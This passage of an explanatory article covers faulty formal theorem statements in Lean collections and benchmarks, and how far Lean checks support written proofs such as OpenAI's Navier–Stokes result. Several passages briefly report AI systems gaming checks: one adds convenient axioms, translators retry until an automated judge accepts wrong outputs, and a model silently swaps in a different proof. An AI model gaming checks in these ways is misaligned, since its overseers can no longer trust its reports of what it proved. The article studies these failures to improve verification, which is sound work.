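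Another question was about a customer with "some" vampires and zombies in the same place. The chatbot answered that a basic policy covered them, and the service reported "Impossible". When tecRacer changed the question to 5 vampires and 10 zombies, the result became "Satisfiable", which the article presents as an improvement. But the policy limits coverage to four vampires per household and forbids keeping vampires and zombies in the same coverage area, so the result should have been "Invalid". One extracted rule does forbid the two creatures from living together, but the rules may not link that ban to whether the customer is covered.

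## Theorem statements in the Formal Conjectures collection and in benchmarks

Mathematicians have begun to review formal theorem statements before anyone tries to prove them, much as Amazon's customers review rules before using them. A prover then works from a statement it did not write and cannot change, so it can't add convenient axioms as GPT-5 did. The statement is still assumed to be correct, but even reviewed statements are wrong fairly often.

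Google DeepMind released Formal Conjectures, an open collection of Lean statements, in May 2025. In the paper *Formal Conjectures*, Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) count 7,559 statements: 1,642 open research problems, 2,923 solved ones, and 2,994 simpler supporting statements. Almost half come from a website that lists the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Each problem has an English version and a Lean version, with the placeholder "sorry" in place of a proof. Nobody can tailor the statements to a proof, because they already exist when someone claims a result. Mathematicians used one of these statements to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and OpenAI used another for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

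### Review and test theorems

People wrote the early entries by hand, but most recent contributors use AI tools. Every entry needs approval from human reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. The reviewers also use language models to compare the Lean and English versions. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, is run on new submissions before they are added to the collection.

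Contributors are expected to supply small test theorems with each new definition. A definition of "prime", for example, might come with proofs that 7 is prime and 1 is not. Test theorems and general facts about definitions make up 36% of the collection, and about 98% of them have proofs.

When a problem requires a value as its answer, the type of that value can change what the Lean statement means. For example, "1/2 × 2 = ?" is true if the solver fills in the rational number 1, because Lean then uses rational arithmetic. It is also true if the solver fills in the natural number 0, because Lean then uses natural-number division, which rounds 1/2 down to 0. The collection therefore fixes the type of the answer in advance.

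Lean still can't check whether an answer is informative. A solver asked for the smallest number with some property could define its answer as "the smallest number with that property", and a person has to reject this.

### Translation, underspecified and source errors

Firsching and colleagues sort misformalizations by where the mistake arose. They classified 291 that contributors had fixed.

| Level | What went wrong | Fixes | Share |
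| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | The English is clear and correct, but the Lean version differs from it | 252 | 86.6% |
| Underspecified | The English is correct but leaves out a detail | 23 | 7.9% |
| Source | The English is not what was intended | 16 | 5.5% |

More than half of the translation errors (140) misrepresent the text, for example by omitting a hypothesis or confusing "for all" with "there is". Another 103 come from overlooking how Lean represents something, and the remaining 9 are slips of syntax such as misplaced parentheses.

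One translation error was in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The Lean version required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. No polynomial could meet this definition, because in Lean every power above the polynomial's degree has coefficient 0, which is even. The corrected version checks only the powers up to the degree.

One underspecified problem comes from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. Green asks whether two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members, must contain a pair of numbers, one from each set, whose sum is composite. He meant large N, as a specialist would assume, but the Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. For N = 1, both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the answer is trivially no.

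Erdős Problem 728 has a source error. In the published version, the question is whether for any positive ε and C there are positive whole numbers a, b and n such that

- a and b are both greater than εn,
- a + b > n + C log n, and
- a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!.

If ε is below 1, one can choose b = n and make a as large as needed. Then a + b − n equals a, so the last condition only requires a! n! to divide n! a!, which is the same number. The corrected problem also sets an upper limit on a + b, so a can no longer be arbitrarily large.

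This is the only one of the 16 source errors that Firsching and colleagues classify as mathematical. The other 15 arose as people repeated a problem from one publication to the next. Formalization can also help correct the sources. For example, after several attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978, missing conditions were added to the English version.

The shares in the table are based only on errors that someone found. They probably understate source errors, because a reviewer who compares the Lean version with the faulty English version it was translated from will see no difference.

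### Different counts of statements and fixes

In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) give other figures for Formal Conjectures: 3,604 statements and 511 merged fixes as of 2 October 2026. They don't explain how they counted.

The project's website hides test theorems and general facts about definitions by default. Leaving these out reduces the count from 7,559 statements to 4,807. The collection also grows quickly, and the larger count seems to be a few weeks newer, which could explain some or all of the remaining gap.

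The collection's growth can't explain why the newer paper reports fewer fixes, unless its figure of 291 is left over from an earlier draft. It could also be that one figure is a count of misformalizations and the other a count of changes to the collection. A single entry can need several changes, and Erdős Problem 128 needed at least four. Neither 291 nor 511 gives an error rate, since both leave out the errors nobody has found.

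### Erdős Problem 124

In November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, on the collection's version of Erdős Problem 124. Aristotle found a proof within hours, and Lean accepted it. The problem had been open for almost 30 years, but the proof was short.

The problem concerns a set of different bases d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For each base, one may choose a number whose digits in that base are all 0 or 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of numbers chosen this way. For example, 11 = 4 + 0 + 7, where 4 is written 11 in base 3, 0 is the choice for base 4, and 7 is written 10 in base 7.

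A number with only the digits 0 and 1 in base d is a sum of distinct powers of d. The available building blocks for the bases 3, 4 and 7 are therefore

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

with one 1 from each base, because d⁰ = 1. A known result called Brown's criterion covers such lists. If the first term is 1, and every later term is at most 1 more than the sum of all the terms before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the list.

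The list always meets this condition. Let x be the next term. For each base d, let dᵐ be the first power not yet listed, which is at least x. The powers of d already listed add up to

1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So x is at most 1 more than the sum of the earlier terms, as Brown's criterion requires.

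The argument depends on having the 1s. Without them, the list for 3, 4 and 7 starts 3, 4, 7, 9, and 1, 2, 5 and 6 are not sums of its terms. One can still ask whether every sufficiently large number is such a sum, but Brown's criterion no longer settles this. This version also needs a condition on common factors, because if all the bases were even, every sum would be even.

In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, explained that the problem has two versions. Aristotle solved the easier one, which Erdős had published in two problem collections in 1997. The harder one comes from *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdös and colleagues, 1996). Bloom speculated that Erdős had the harder version in mind in 1997 and miswrote it. But he noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy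 argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion.

The collection's current entry, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, has a theorem for each version of the problem. In the first, the powers start at d⁰, and the entry credits Alexeev and Aristotle with the solution. In the second, they start at dᵏ with k ≠ 0, so d⁰ = 1 is not available.

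Two papers describe different flaws in the Lean statement. Firsching and colleagues report that it initially had an unintended extra hypothesis. An extra hypothesis weakens a theorem, but Aristotle's proof never used this one, so the proof also works without it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* calls the statement a misformalization because it is weaker than Erdős intended. This refers to the missing restriction on the powers, which Erdős's own 1997 wording also lacked. That is a source error if Erdős miswrote the problem, but if he meant what he wrote, Aristotle solved an easy problem that few people had tried.

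### How proof attempts expose bad statements

A surprisingly easy proof of an open problem is a reason to reread the formal statement. When news of Aristotle's proof appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the Lean version was right. A disproof of a known theorem, or of an easy special case, is even stronger evidence that the statement or its definitions are wrong.

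Automated provers regularly try to prove and disprove statements across Formal Conjectures. Firsching and colleagues report that inspecting the results mainly reveals misformalizations. For example, AlphaProof found a trivial solution to a draft of Erdős Problem 918 because the draft required a quantity to equal a certain infinite number rather than be at most that number. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports that AI systems working on Erdős problems found a missing hypothesis in Problem 56 and the condition m ≠ 0 in Problem 480 where n ≠ 0 was meant.

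Such runs can catch errors at any of the three levels, including source errors, because they don't compare the Lean version with the English one. But an unexpected proof doesn't always mean the statement is flawed. Firsching and colleagues randomly sampled 100 open problems for testing provers, and 17 of these have since moved to the solved category. Thirteen have formal proofs, three had already been settled in the literature, and one follows from another new result. A person therefore has to inspect every claimed solution to an open problem.

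### Errors that leave the problem just as hard

Proof attempts give no warning if a wrong statement is about as hard as the right one. Firsching and colleagues found evidence of this when they audited a second set of 100 statements, drawn at random from everything except the open problems. They found 14 unfaithful ones:

- Seven had small changes in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the intended ones.
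- Four were impossible to prove as written.
- Three were weaker than intended, and at most two of these had a trivial proof.

Anyone who watches only for surprising results would miss the first seven. A prover may fail on such a statement or find a proof of reasonable length, and one would expect either result from the correct version too.

Provers can also miss the unprovable statements, though these should be easier to catch. AlphaProof tried all 100 statements ten times at each of two levels of effort and never disproved any of them. When a prover fails, an unprovable statement looks the same as a hard one. This is a bigger problem for open conjectures, where provers are expected to fail.

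Readers are more likely to notice a weak statement in mathematics than in program verification, because its proof may be suspiciously short. Short proofs are common in program verification, so a short proof there is not a warning sign.

The 14% figure is a lower bound, because the audit may have missed errors. Half of the sample also consisted of supporting statements such as test theorems, most of which already have proofs. The errors probably had little effect on measured scores. The best system in the paper, Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean, proved 68% of the statements, and the three weak statements could account for at most 3 percentage points of that score.

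### Fifty theorems from the Annals of Mathematics

Browning and colleagues formalized the main results of 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. They wrote the statements by hand over ten months, using only the definitions in Mathlib and a few of their own. They then reviewed every statement for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and differences from the paper, and wrote to the papers' authors when the meaning was unclear.

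They asked language models to audit the files only after this, using Claude Fable 5 first, then GPT-5.6 Sol, then Claude again. They prompted the models to look for subtle errors in the statements and definitions, and suggested proving or disproving special cases. People reviewed everything the models reported.

| Result of the audits | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| No significant problem | 32 |
| Mistake in the formalization | 11 |
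| Missing assumption in the published paper | 7 |

Specialists had written and reviewed the 50 statements, but 11 of them (22%) were wrong. The researchers had started with the easiest cases and rated 36 of the statements at the lowest of five difficulty levels, which means that Mathlib already had every definition needed. The paper doesn't describe the 11 mistakes, so it is unclear how serious they were or whether a proof attempt would have exposed them.

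The problems in the published papers were mostly trivial, but each of the seven missing assumptions made a theorem false as stated. For instance, a theorem about polynomials of degree n fails for n = 2. In another paper, a bound includes the logarithm of a number that could be 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the theorem would require a positive quantity to be at most 0. Human reviewers had already caught slips in two other papers, including a definition with "least" where the author meant "greatest".

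Browning and colleagues corrected these slips in the Lean statements to match what the original authors presumably meant, whereas a faithful translation would have copied them. Correcting them is usually the right choice for a theorem, but the Lean statement then no longer agrees word for word with its source, and a reader has to trust the correction too.

They fixed all the mistakes before releasing the dataset and have learned of no others since. By 2 October 2026, about six weeks after the dataset appeared on a public leaderboard, provers had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. Those 40 are therefore provable, though they could still be weaker than the originals.

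More errors may remain, since the models could all miss the same ones. The paper doesn't report how many mistakes each of the three audits found. If the third audit still found new mistakes, a fourth might find more.

### Defects in miniF2F and other benchmarks

Older benchmarks have more errors. miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, has long been a standard test for provers. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the Lean and English versions differed for more than half of the problems. They corrected over 300 Lean statements and found 16 problems that were impossible to prove as written.

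Many of the other Lean statements were too easy because they left out part of the goal, added a helpful assumption, or contained the answer that a contestant would have had to find. Ospanov and colleagues released two corrected versions. In the first, the Lean and English statements match but often include the answer. The second restores the original competition problems, so the solver must also find the answer or choose among the options.

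To measure the effect, they had one model translate each English problem into Lean and another prove the result. They scored the proofs in two ways, once with credit for everything Lean accepted and once with no credit if the proved statement was much simpler than the original problem. These are the results on half of the benchmark for one of the stronger combinations, Kimina's translator with the prover Goedel-V2-7B:

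| Version of miniF2F | Credit for all accepted proofs | No credit for much simpler problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| Corrected, answers often given | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| Corrected, competition form | 65.6% | 61.5% |

More than a third of the successes on the original benchmark were proofs of problems that had become much simpler. On the corrected versions, the first score fell because the problems were harder, and the second rose because far fewer proofs lost credit.

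The experiment also shows how an automated judge can overstate the quality of translations. When the translators could make up to 128 attempts per problem, a language-model judge accepted 97.5% of the results from a translator called Herald and 98.4% of those from Kimina's, while human reviewers accepted 62.7% and 90.6%. When the translators had only one attempt, the judge was stricter than the humans, accepting 58.6% of Kimina's translations while they accepted 88.1%. The reversal is probably because a system with many attempts keeps producing translations until the judge accepts one, which gives the judge more chances to accept a wrong translation.

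*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* covers 13 versions of five benchmarks, including miniF2F, with about 10,000 problems in total. Its automatic checks look for patterns such as division without a guarantee that the divisor is nonzero. They produced 4,833 warnings and certified a defect in 398 cases, for example by finding values that make the theorem false. These totals don't give the share of bad problems, because they count the same defect again in each version of a benchmark, and 199 of the 398 certified defects are axioms in ProverBench.

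One ProverBench error was already in the English source. The problem gives a formula for all whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, using u = y − 2x:

x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ.

For n = 1, this gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5. But the left side of the original equation is then 28 and the right side is 40. The formula has x and u the wrong way round. Swapping them gives x = 1 and y = 4, which makes both sides 16. Trying a single value reveals this mistake, which would not show up in a comparison of the Lean and English versions.

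Defects can lower scores as well as raise them. The researchers tested two provers on 20 unprovable statements with certified defects. Neither prover solved any, but after the statements were corrected, one solved 3 and the other solved 2. In another benchmark, ProofNet, correcting the weak statements lowered the scores. A benchmark with both kinds of defect could have a plausible overall score even though many of the individual results mean little.

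Language models can help find these errors but also raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its reports were correct. The models that audited the *Annals* statements are newer, and Browning and colleagues don't report how many of the models' findings were mistaken.

### False statements in a statistics library

Zhang, Lee and Liu (*AI4SLT*, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to build a Lean library of statistical learning theory with about 30,000 lines. The researchers planned the proofs and the model worked out the details. Three false statements survived several rounds of review by the model.

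One of them assumed that a rectangle with the curve's height at the left end covers the area under the curve. This is true if the curve only falls, but can be false if it rises. For example, the curve y = x has height 0 at the left end of the interval from 0 to 1, so the rectangle has no area, while the area under the curve is 1/2. Another statement gave a bound that didn't follow from its assumptions, and the third was impossible for some values.

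The model kept leaving gaps in the proofs of these statements and suggested ever larger changes to the code around them, but it did not conclude that the statements were false. The researchers discovered that they were false by constructing counterexamples themselves. They now recommend that people review every statement before trying to prove it, and check it again if the proof stays unfinished.

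The paper introduces the three cases as examples of successful proofs of false statements, but it also reports that the model never finished these proofs.

The three statements also seem to have been intermediate steps. Like bad loop invariants, they could waste many hours, but no final theorem could rely on them unless they were proved.

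## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that under the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of fluid motion, a smoothly moving fluid can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Whether this can happen is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. OpenAI published a written proof of more than 160 pages and a version in Lean. The Lean theorem was already stated in Formal Conjectures, so the models that wrote the proof could not adapt the statement to suit their proof.

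### The announced result

The equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f and ∇·u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f an outside force. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

The official problem lists four alternatives, and a proof of any one settles it. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force always keeps moving smoothly. Under C and D, for some smooth starting velocity and smooth force, no smooth solution lasts forever. C concerns unbounded space, and D concerns space that repeats periodically. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* claims to prove C and D, which leaves open whether smooth motion can break down without an outside force.

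Writing down a flow that blows up is easy, because the first equation gives the force that would produce it. The hard part is keeping that force smooth up to and through the moment of blowup. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inward and shrinks. If τ is the time left, the core's radius is proportional to about τ^(1/2), its length to τ^(1/2 − h) and its speed to τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a positive number below 1/100. The energy is proportional to volume times speed squared:

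τ^(3/2 − h) × τ^(−1 − 2h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h).

The core's energy shrinks to zero while its speed grows without limit. In a ring around the core, this flow alone would need an unbounded force. The proof adds small oscillating pulses there, which carry momentum in a way that cancels the unbounded part of that force.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof within 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

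### A statement fixed in advance

Small mistakes in the formal statement could make this theorem trivial. For instance, if the Lean version of C didn't require the force to be smooth, any force with a sudden jump would be enough to prove it. A smooth velocity and pressure make the left side of the first equation smooth, so it can't equal a force that jumps. The theorem would also be trivial if the Lean version allowed a starting velocity that violates the second equation, because no solution could start from it.

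Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, the entry in Formal Conjectures, excludes both shortcuts. It requires a smooth force and a smooth starting velocity that satisfies the second equation. For C, both must also fade quickly at large distances. The entry was in the collection by May 2026, months before the proof. It includes small test theorems, such as one showing that a constant velocity field has zero divergence. It also notes that Lean sets the divergence to 0 wherever the velocity has no derivative. The entry requires solutions to be smooth, so this convention cannot make a rough flow count as incompressible.

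An earlier Lean version of the problem, from a different project, appears to have misstated it. Morrison (2025) pointed out on the Lean forum that its final statement was "existence or breakdown" for a single problem whose initial conditions were already chosen. That is close to saying that a solution either exists or doesn't. In January 2026, Vergo and Skrivan (2026) discussed a claimed proof that used this project's formalization. Skrivan thought the formalization was wrong, in part because it attached a finite time to each solution, whereas the prize problem concerns all future time.

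A fixed file also makes a claimed proof easier to test. Rute (2025) describes a proposal to put every open problem in its own file, so that anyone could see whether a claimed solution had changed the theorem or added axioms. codeKK's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, a copy of the description of OpenAI's code, refers readers to instructions for checking the proofs with comparator, the tool that confirms a proof matches a given statement. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) appears to prove a theorem from a challenge file that other mathematicians had published with the proof left blank.

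Someone still has to check that the fixed statement matches what the Clay Institute meant, since reviewed entries in Formal Conjectures are sometimes wrong. But this check requires reading only a few definitions and one theorem for each alternative, however long the proof is.

### Reactions up to December 2026

Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled it had been solved. The magazine's article, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but that it still had to hold up to further scrutiny. Diego Córdoba, whose work with Luis Martínez-Zoroa had prepared the way, was more cautious, telling Scientific American that it would be a big surprise "if it's done". *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) states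 that no refereed independent verification existed as of 12 September.

Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University, have done the most substantial work on the written proof. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) calls OpenAI's work "a major advance" and rewrites the construction of the vortex in a more readable form. *Part II*, which followed in November, does the same for the pulses and reaches the same conclusion, a flow that blows up under a smooth force. Lei and Ren claim no original mathematical contribution.

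Lei and Ren's account is good evidence that the written argument works in outline, though it is itself a preprint. It does not confirm every step of OpenAI's version, because Lei and Ren changed some of them. For example, they use a new model of the vortex core, and they choose the pulses to match the whole imbalance in the surrounding ring, whereas OpenAI first matched only its leading part.

The Clay Mathematics Institute cannot rule on the proof before late 2028. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute considers a solution only after it has been published in a qualifying outlet and at least two years have passed. The solution must also have gained broad acceptance among mathematicians, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*.

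### A true theorem and a wrong proof

The Lean check supports the claim that the theorem is true. It doesn't show that the written proof is correct, because Lean checks only the Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (October 2026) that people were in danger of confusing the two claims.

They demonstrate the difference with a simple theorem: if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra this proof and asked for a Lean version:

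- The roots of p are −1, which counts twice, and 1, which counts once.
- Hence p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)².
- Both factors are nonnegative for x ≥ −1, so p(x) ≥ 0.

The factorization is wrong. At x = 0 it gives −1, but p(0) = 1. The last step is wrong as well, because x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorization is

p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1),

where the square is never negative and x + 1 is nonnegative for x ≥ −1. The model found this factorization and used it in a Lean proof, which Lean accepted. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the proof it was supposed to translate is still wrong.

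In a second example, the written proof was correct, but the Lean version used a different proof. The theorem is that if A is a symmetric matrix of real numbers, the diagonal entries of A² have a nonnegative sum. The written proof first changes coordinates so that only the diagonal entries of A can be nonzero. The model skipped this step and added up the squares of all the entries. For a 2 × 2 matrix with a and c on the diagonal and b in the other two places, the sum is a² + 2b² + c², which cannot be negative.

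Both results follow from the task's only requirement, which is that Lean accept a proof of the theorem. The model revises its Lean code until that happens, and no step compares the accepted proof with the written one. If the written proof has an error, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues then compared parts of OpenAI's paper with the Lean code. One of their two examples is Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions of two variables that repeat with period 1 in each. The lemma reverses a derivative N, taken in the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1). Given a function F whose average is zero, it finds the function N⁻¹F whose derivative in that direction is F. It also bounds the derivatives of N⁻¹F by those of F:

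- Paper: the derivatives of N⁻¹F up to order m are at most a constant times the largest derivative of F up to order m + 4.
- Lean: the same, but with m + 5.

The Lean version is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of F.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Both write F as a sum of waves, each with a pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂) that gives its frequency in the two directions. Reversing N divides each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, which can be close to zero. For k = (12, −5) it is about −0.03, so the division makes that wave many times larger. In the worst case, the division multiplies a wave's size by a factor proportional to its frequency, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by a further factor proportional to the mth power of the frequency.

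| | Paper | Lean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Powers of decay from the derivatives of F | m + 4 | m + 5 |
| Lost to the m derivatives of the result | m | m |
| Lost to the division | 1 | 1 |
| Powers of decay left | 3 | 4 |

In two dimensions, the sum converges if more than two powers are left. Three are therefore enough, and the paper's short argument appears to be sound. The Lean proof relies on a general-purpose lemma that uses four.

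The other example is equation (10.19) in the paper, which bounds the effect of pressure. The bound is used in the last part of the argument to prove that any smooth solution with bounded energy must agree with the constructed flow until the blowup. The constructed flow's blowup would not by itself prove alternative C, because a different flow with the same start and force might stay smooth.

The Lean code reaches the same conclusion as the paper through a different bound, which also involves the derivatives of the difference between the two flows. The paper cites a theorem for this step. The model may have changed the argument because the Lean code uses a simpler fact that is easier to prove from scratch.

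GPT-6 Astra found each of these mismatches in a little over three minutes, after Bastounis and colleagues told it which passage concerned them. Checking its answers by hand took them much longer. They expect to find more mismatches, including in OpenAI's Lean proof of a related result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They have examined that proof only briefly so far.

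### How much the Lean proof supports the paper

Bastounis and colleagues show that the Lean proof is not a step-by-step translation of OpenAI's paper, so the paper still needs ordinary peer review. They say explicitly that they make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct. Neither of their Navier–Stokes examples is an error in the paper or casts doubt on the Lean theorem.

In their abstract, they go further and claim that this kind of check "may offer no confidence" in the written argument. That applies to the cubic, where a model can easily find its own proof, but less well to Navier–Stokes, where nobody knew another proof that the model could have substituted. The Lean code also has close counterparts to the paper's estimates, even where the details differ. Both therefore probably use the same construction, and if so, the Lean proof is considerable evidence that the construction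 works. It is much weaker evidence for any particular line of the paper, since the model may have corrected a mistake in the Lean version and left it in the written one.

Such a mistake makes no difference to someone who only wants to know whether alternative C is true, but it matters to mathematicians who want to learn the method or use one of its lemmas. For example, a researcher who needs the estimate with four derivatives cannot cite the Lean code for it.

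Two papers from November 2026 cite the critique, the one on the Calderón problem and *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), but neither replies to it. The description of OpenAI's code, which refers to formalizations of "the results presented in" the papers, suggests one possible answer. If "the results" means the main theorems, the Lean proofs can use different arguments from those in the papers. A reader could still easily take the description to mean that Lean had checked the papers themselves.

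### A translation problem that no program can solve

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of automatically translating texts that define an object without showing that it exists.

In their example, a textbook gives a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity holds for every number r, but if no such n exists, r is undefined and the statement has no clear meaning.

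| Polynomial | Smallest n without a solution | r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2x₁ + 2x₂ − n | 1, because 2x₁ + 2x₂ is always even | 1/2 |
| x₁ + x₂ − n | none, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always works | undefined |

A careless Lean translation works for both. Lean's standard function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The set is empty in the second case, so Lean sets n = 0 and r = 1 and accepts the proof that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1.

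According to Bastounis and colleagues, a faithful translator would have to recognize the second case and refuse to translate it. They prove that no program can do this for every polynomial when there are at least nine unknowns. The proof uses a known result that polynomial equations can encode computer programs. For any program, there is a polynomial whose equation has a solution exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. So the number n exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.

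This is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program stops on a given input and which no program can solve. Even a device that solved the halting problem could not always decide whether a program runs forever on some input. The statement that a program halts has the form "there is a step at which the program stops", while the statement that n exists adds a "for all" after the "there is", as in "there is an n such that for all x₁, …, xₖ the polynomial is not zero".

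Definitions with more alternations of "there is" and "for all" lead to even harder problems. The levels of the arithmetical hierarchy correspond to the number of alternations, and the theorem shows that the translator's problem occurs at every level from the second upward. The paper summarizes this by calling faithful autoformalization "harder than any computational problem", where "any computational problem" means any problem at a finite level of a broader hierarchy.

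The theorem shows that no program can handle every possible text of this kind, but it doesn't show how often a program fails on texts that people write. Finding loop invariants is also impossible in general, yet LORIS succeeded on nearly all of its test programs. The theorem applies equally to all models, so it can't explain why newer ones translate much more faithfully than older ones.

It also assumes a translator that must always give an answer. A more cautious system could require a proof that n exists before using it and, if it found none, report that it was unsure. This system would leave some good sentences untranslated, but it would not make this mistake. A human referee would similarly ask the textbook's author to show that n exists. Most of the mistakes in earlier sections, such as reversing "only members may vote", are unrelated to undecidability, because the model mistranslates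 a sentence whose meaning is clear.

### Meta's 26 textbooks

For a single theorem, a person can read the statement and ignore how the proof was written, but a translated textbook contains thousands of statements and definitions. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations and about 500,000 lines of code.

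"Verified" means that Lean accepted the code, but here the model had also written the definitions and theorem statements. Meta's project did check whether these were faithful, mainly with other language models. Lean users who looked at the results reported serious problems:

- Jack McCarthy examined one book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had been formalized. He could not find one without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%.
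- Brian Nugent examined the algebraic geometry book and found that the parts the system had proved, about 60% of the book by Meta's count, were exactly those already in Mathlib.
- Christian Merten disputed that the project had produced anything useful in this area.

These are forum comments on individual books, selected by critics of the method, so they don't give an error rate for all 26. But the gap between 56% and 0% for one book is far too large for a few bad translations to explain. If McCarthy is right, the number of declarations that Lean accepted didn't indicate how much of that book the system had translated.

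Wrong definitions do the most damage because they change the meaning of every later statement that mentions them, and Lean doesn't check whether a definition matches its source. A proved theorem that misstates its source is still true, so later proofs can safely use it. If only 1% of 45,000 declarations were unfaithful, a reader would have to find 450 of them.

The length of a proof is a much smaller problem. Bastounis and colleagues mention Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines of Lean code. Nobody will read all of it, but the theorem is only that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Anyone who knows Lean can check a formal version of that statement in minutes.

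### LeanMarathon: separate target statements

Research papers fall between a single theorem and a textbook. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, present a system that translates whole papers but treats a few main theorems differently from the rest. Human researchers specify these target theorems, and the system keeps their wording separate from the Lean file it is building. Four kinds of agents, all based on language models, then do the work:

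- The Blueprinter reads the paper and the target statements and writes an outline in Lean, with every definition and lemma but no proofs.
- The Target-Reviewer compares each target statement with its Lean version. It can report a mismatch but cannot edit the file.
- Workers prove the lemmas one at a time, starting with those that depend on nothing unproved.
- The Refiner repairs problems that the others report.

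Large-scale proving begins only after the Target-Reviewer accepts the target theorems, because a mistake in them would make the rest of the work useless. A badly translated intermediate lemma, like a bad loop invariant, only wastes time, because the system can split, change or replace the lemma.

LeanMarathon proved all seven target theorems from two recent papers on Erdős problems in three runs without human help. Including supporting results, it proved 258 lemmas and theorems. A commercial single-agent system failed on both papers after tens of hours.

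The seven Lean statements and the definitions they use still have to be trusted, and language models both wrote and reviewed them. OpenAI had stronger protection when it used a Lean statement that other people had already written and published. But a specialist who doubts the review can read the seven statements and their definitions, whereas reading a library of 45,000 declarations is not practical.

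LeanMarathon also addresses part of the problem that Bastounis and colleagues describe. Each lemma in the Lean file has a version in ordinary mathematical language beside it, with a written proof that cites the earlier lemmas it uses. A program rejects any change that leaves the written proof citing different lemmas from those the Lean proof uses. This check would probably expose a Lean proof that took a completely different route from the written one, but not a lemma with five derivatives where the text has four. The Workers may also rewrite the text beside a lemma, so the check compares the Lean proof with LeanMarathon's own written version, which can differ from the paper the researchers started with.
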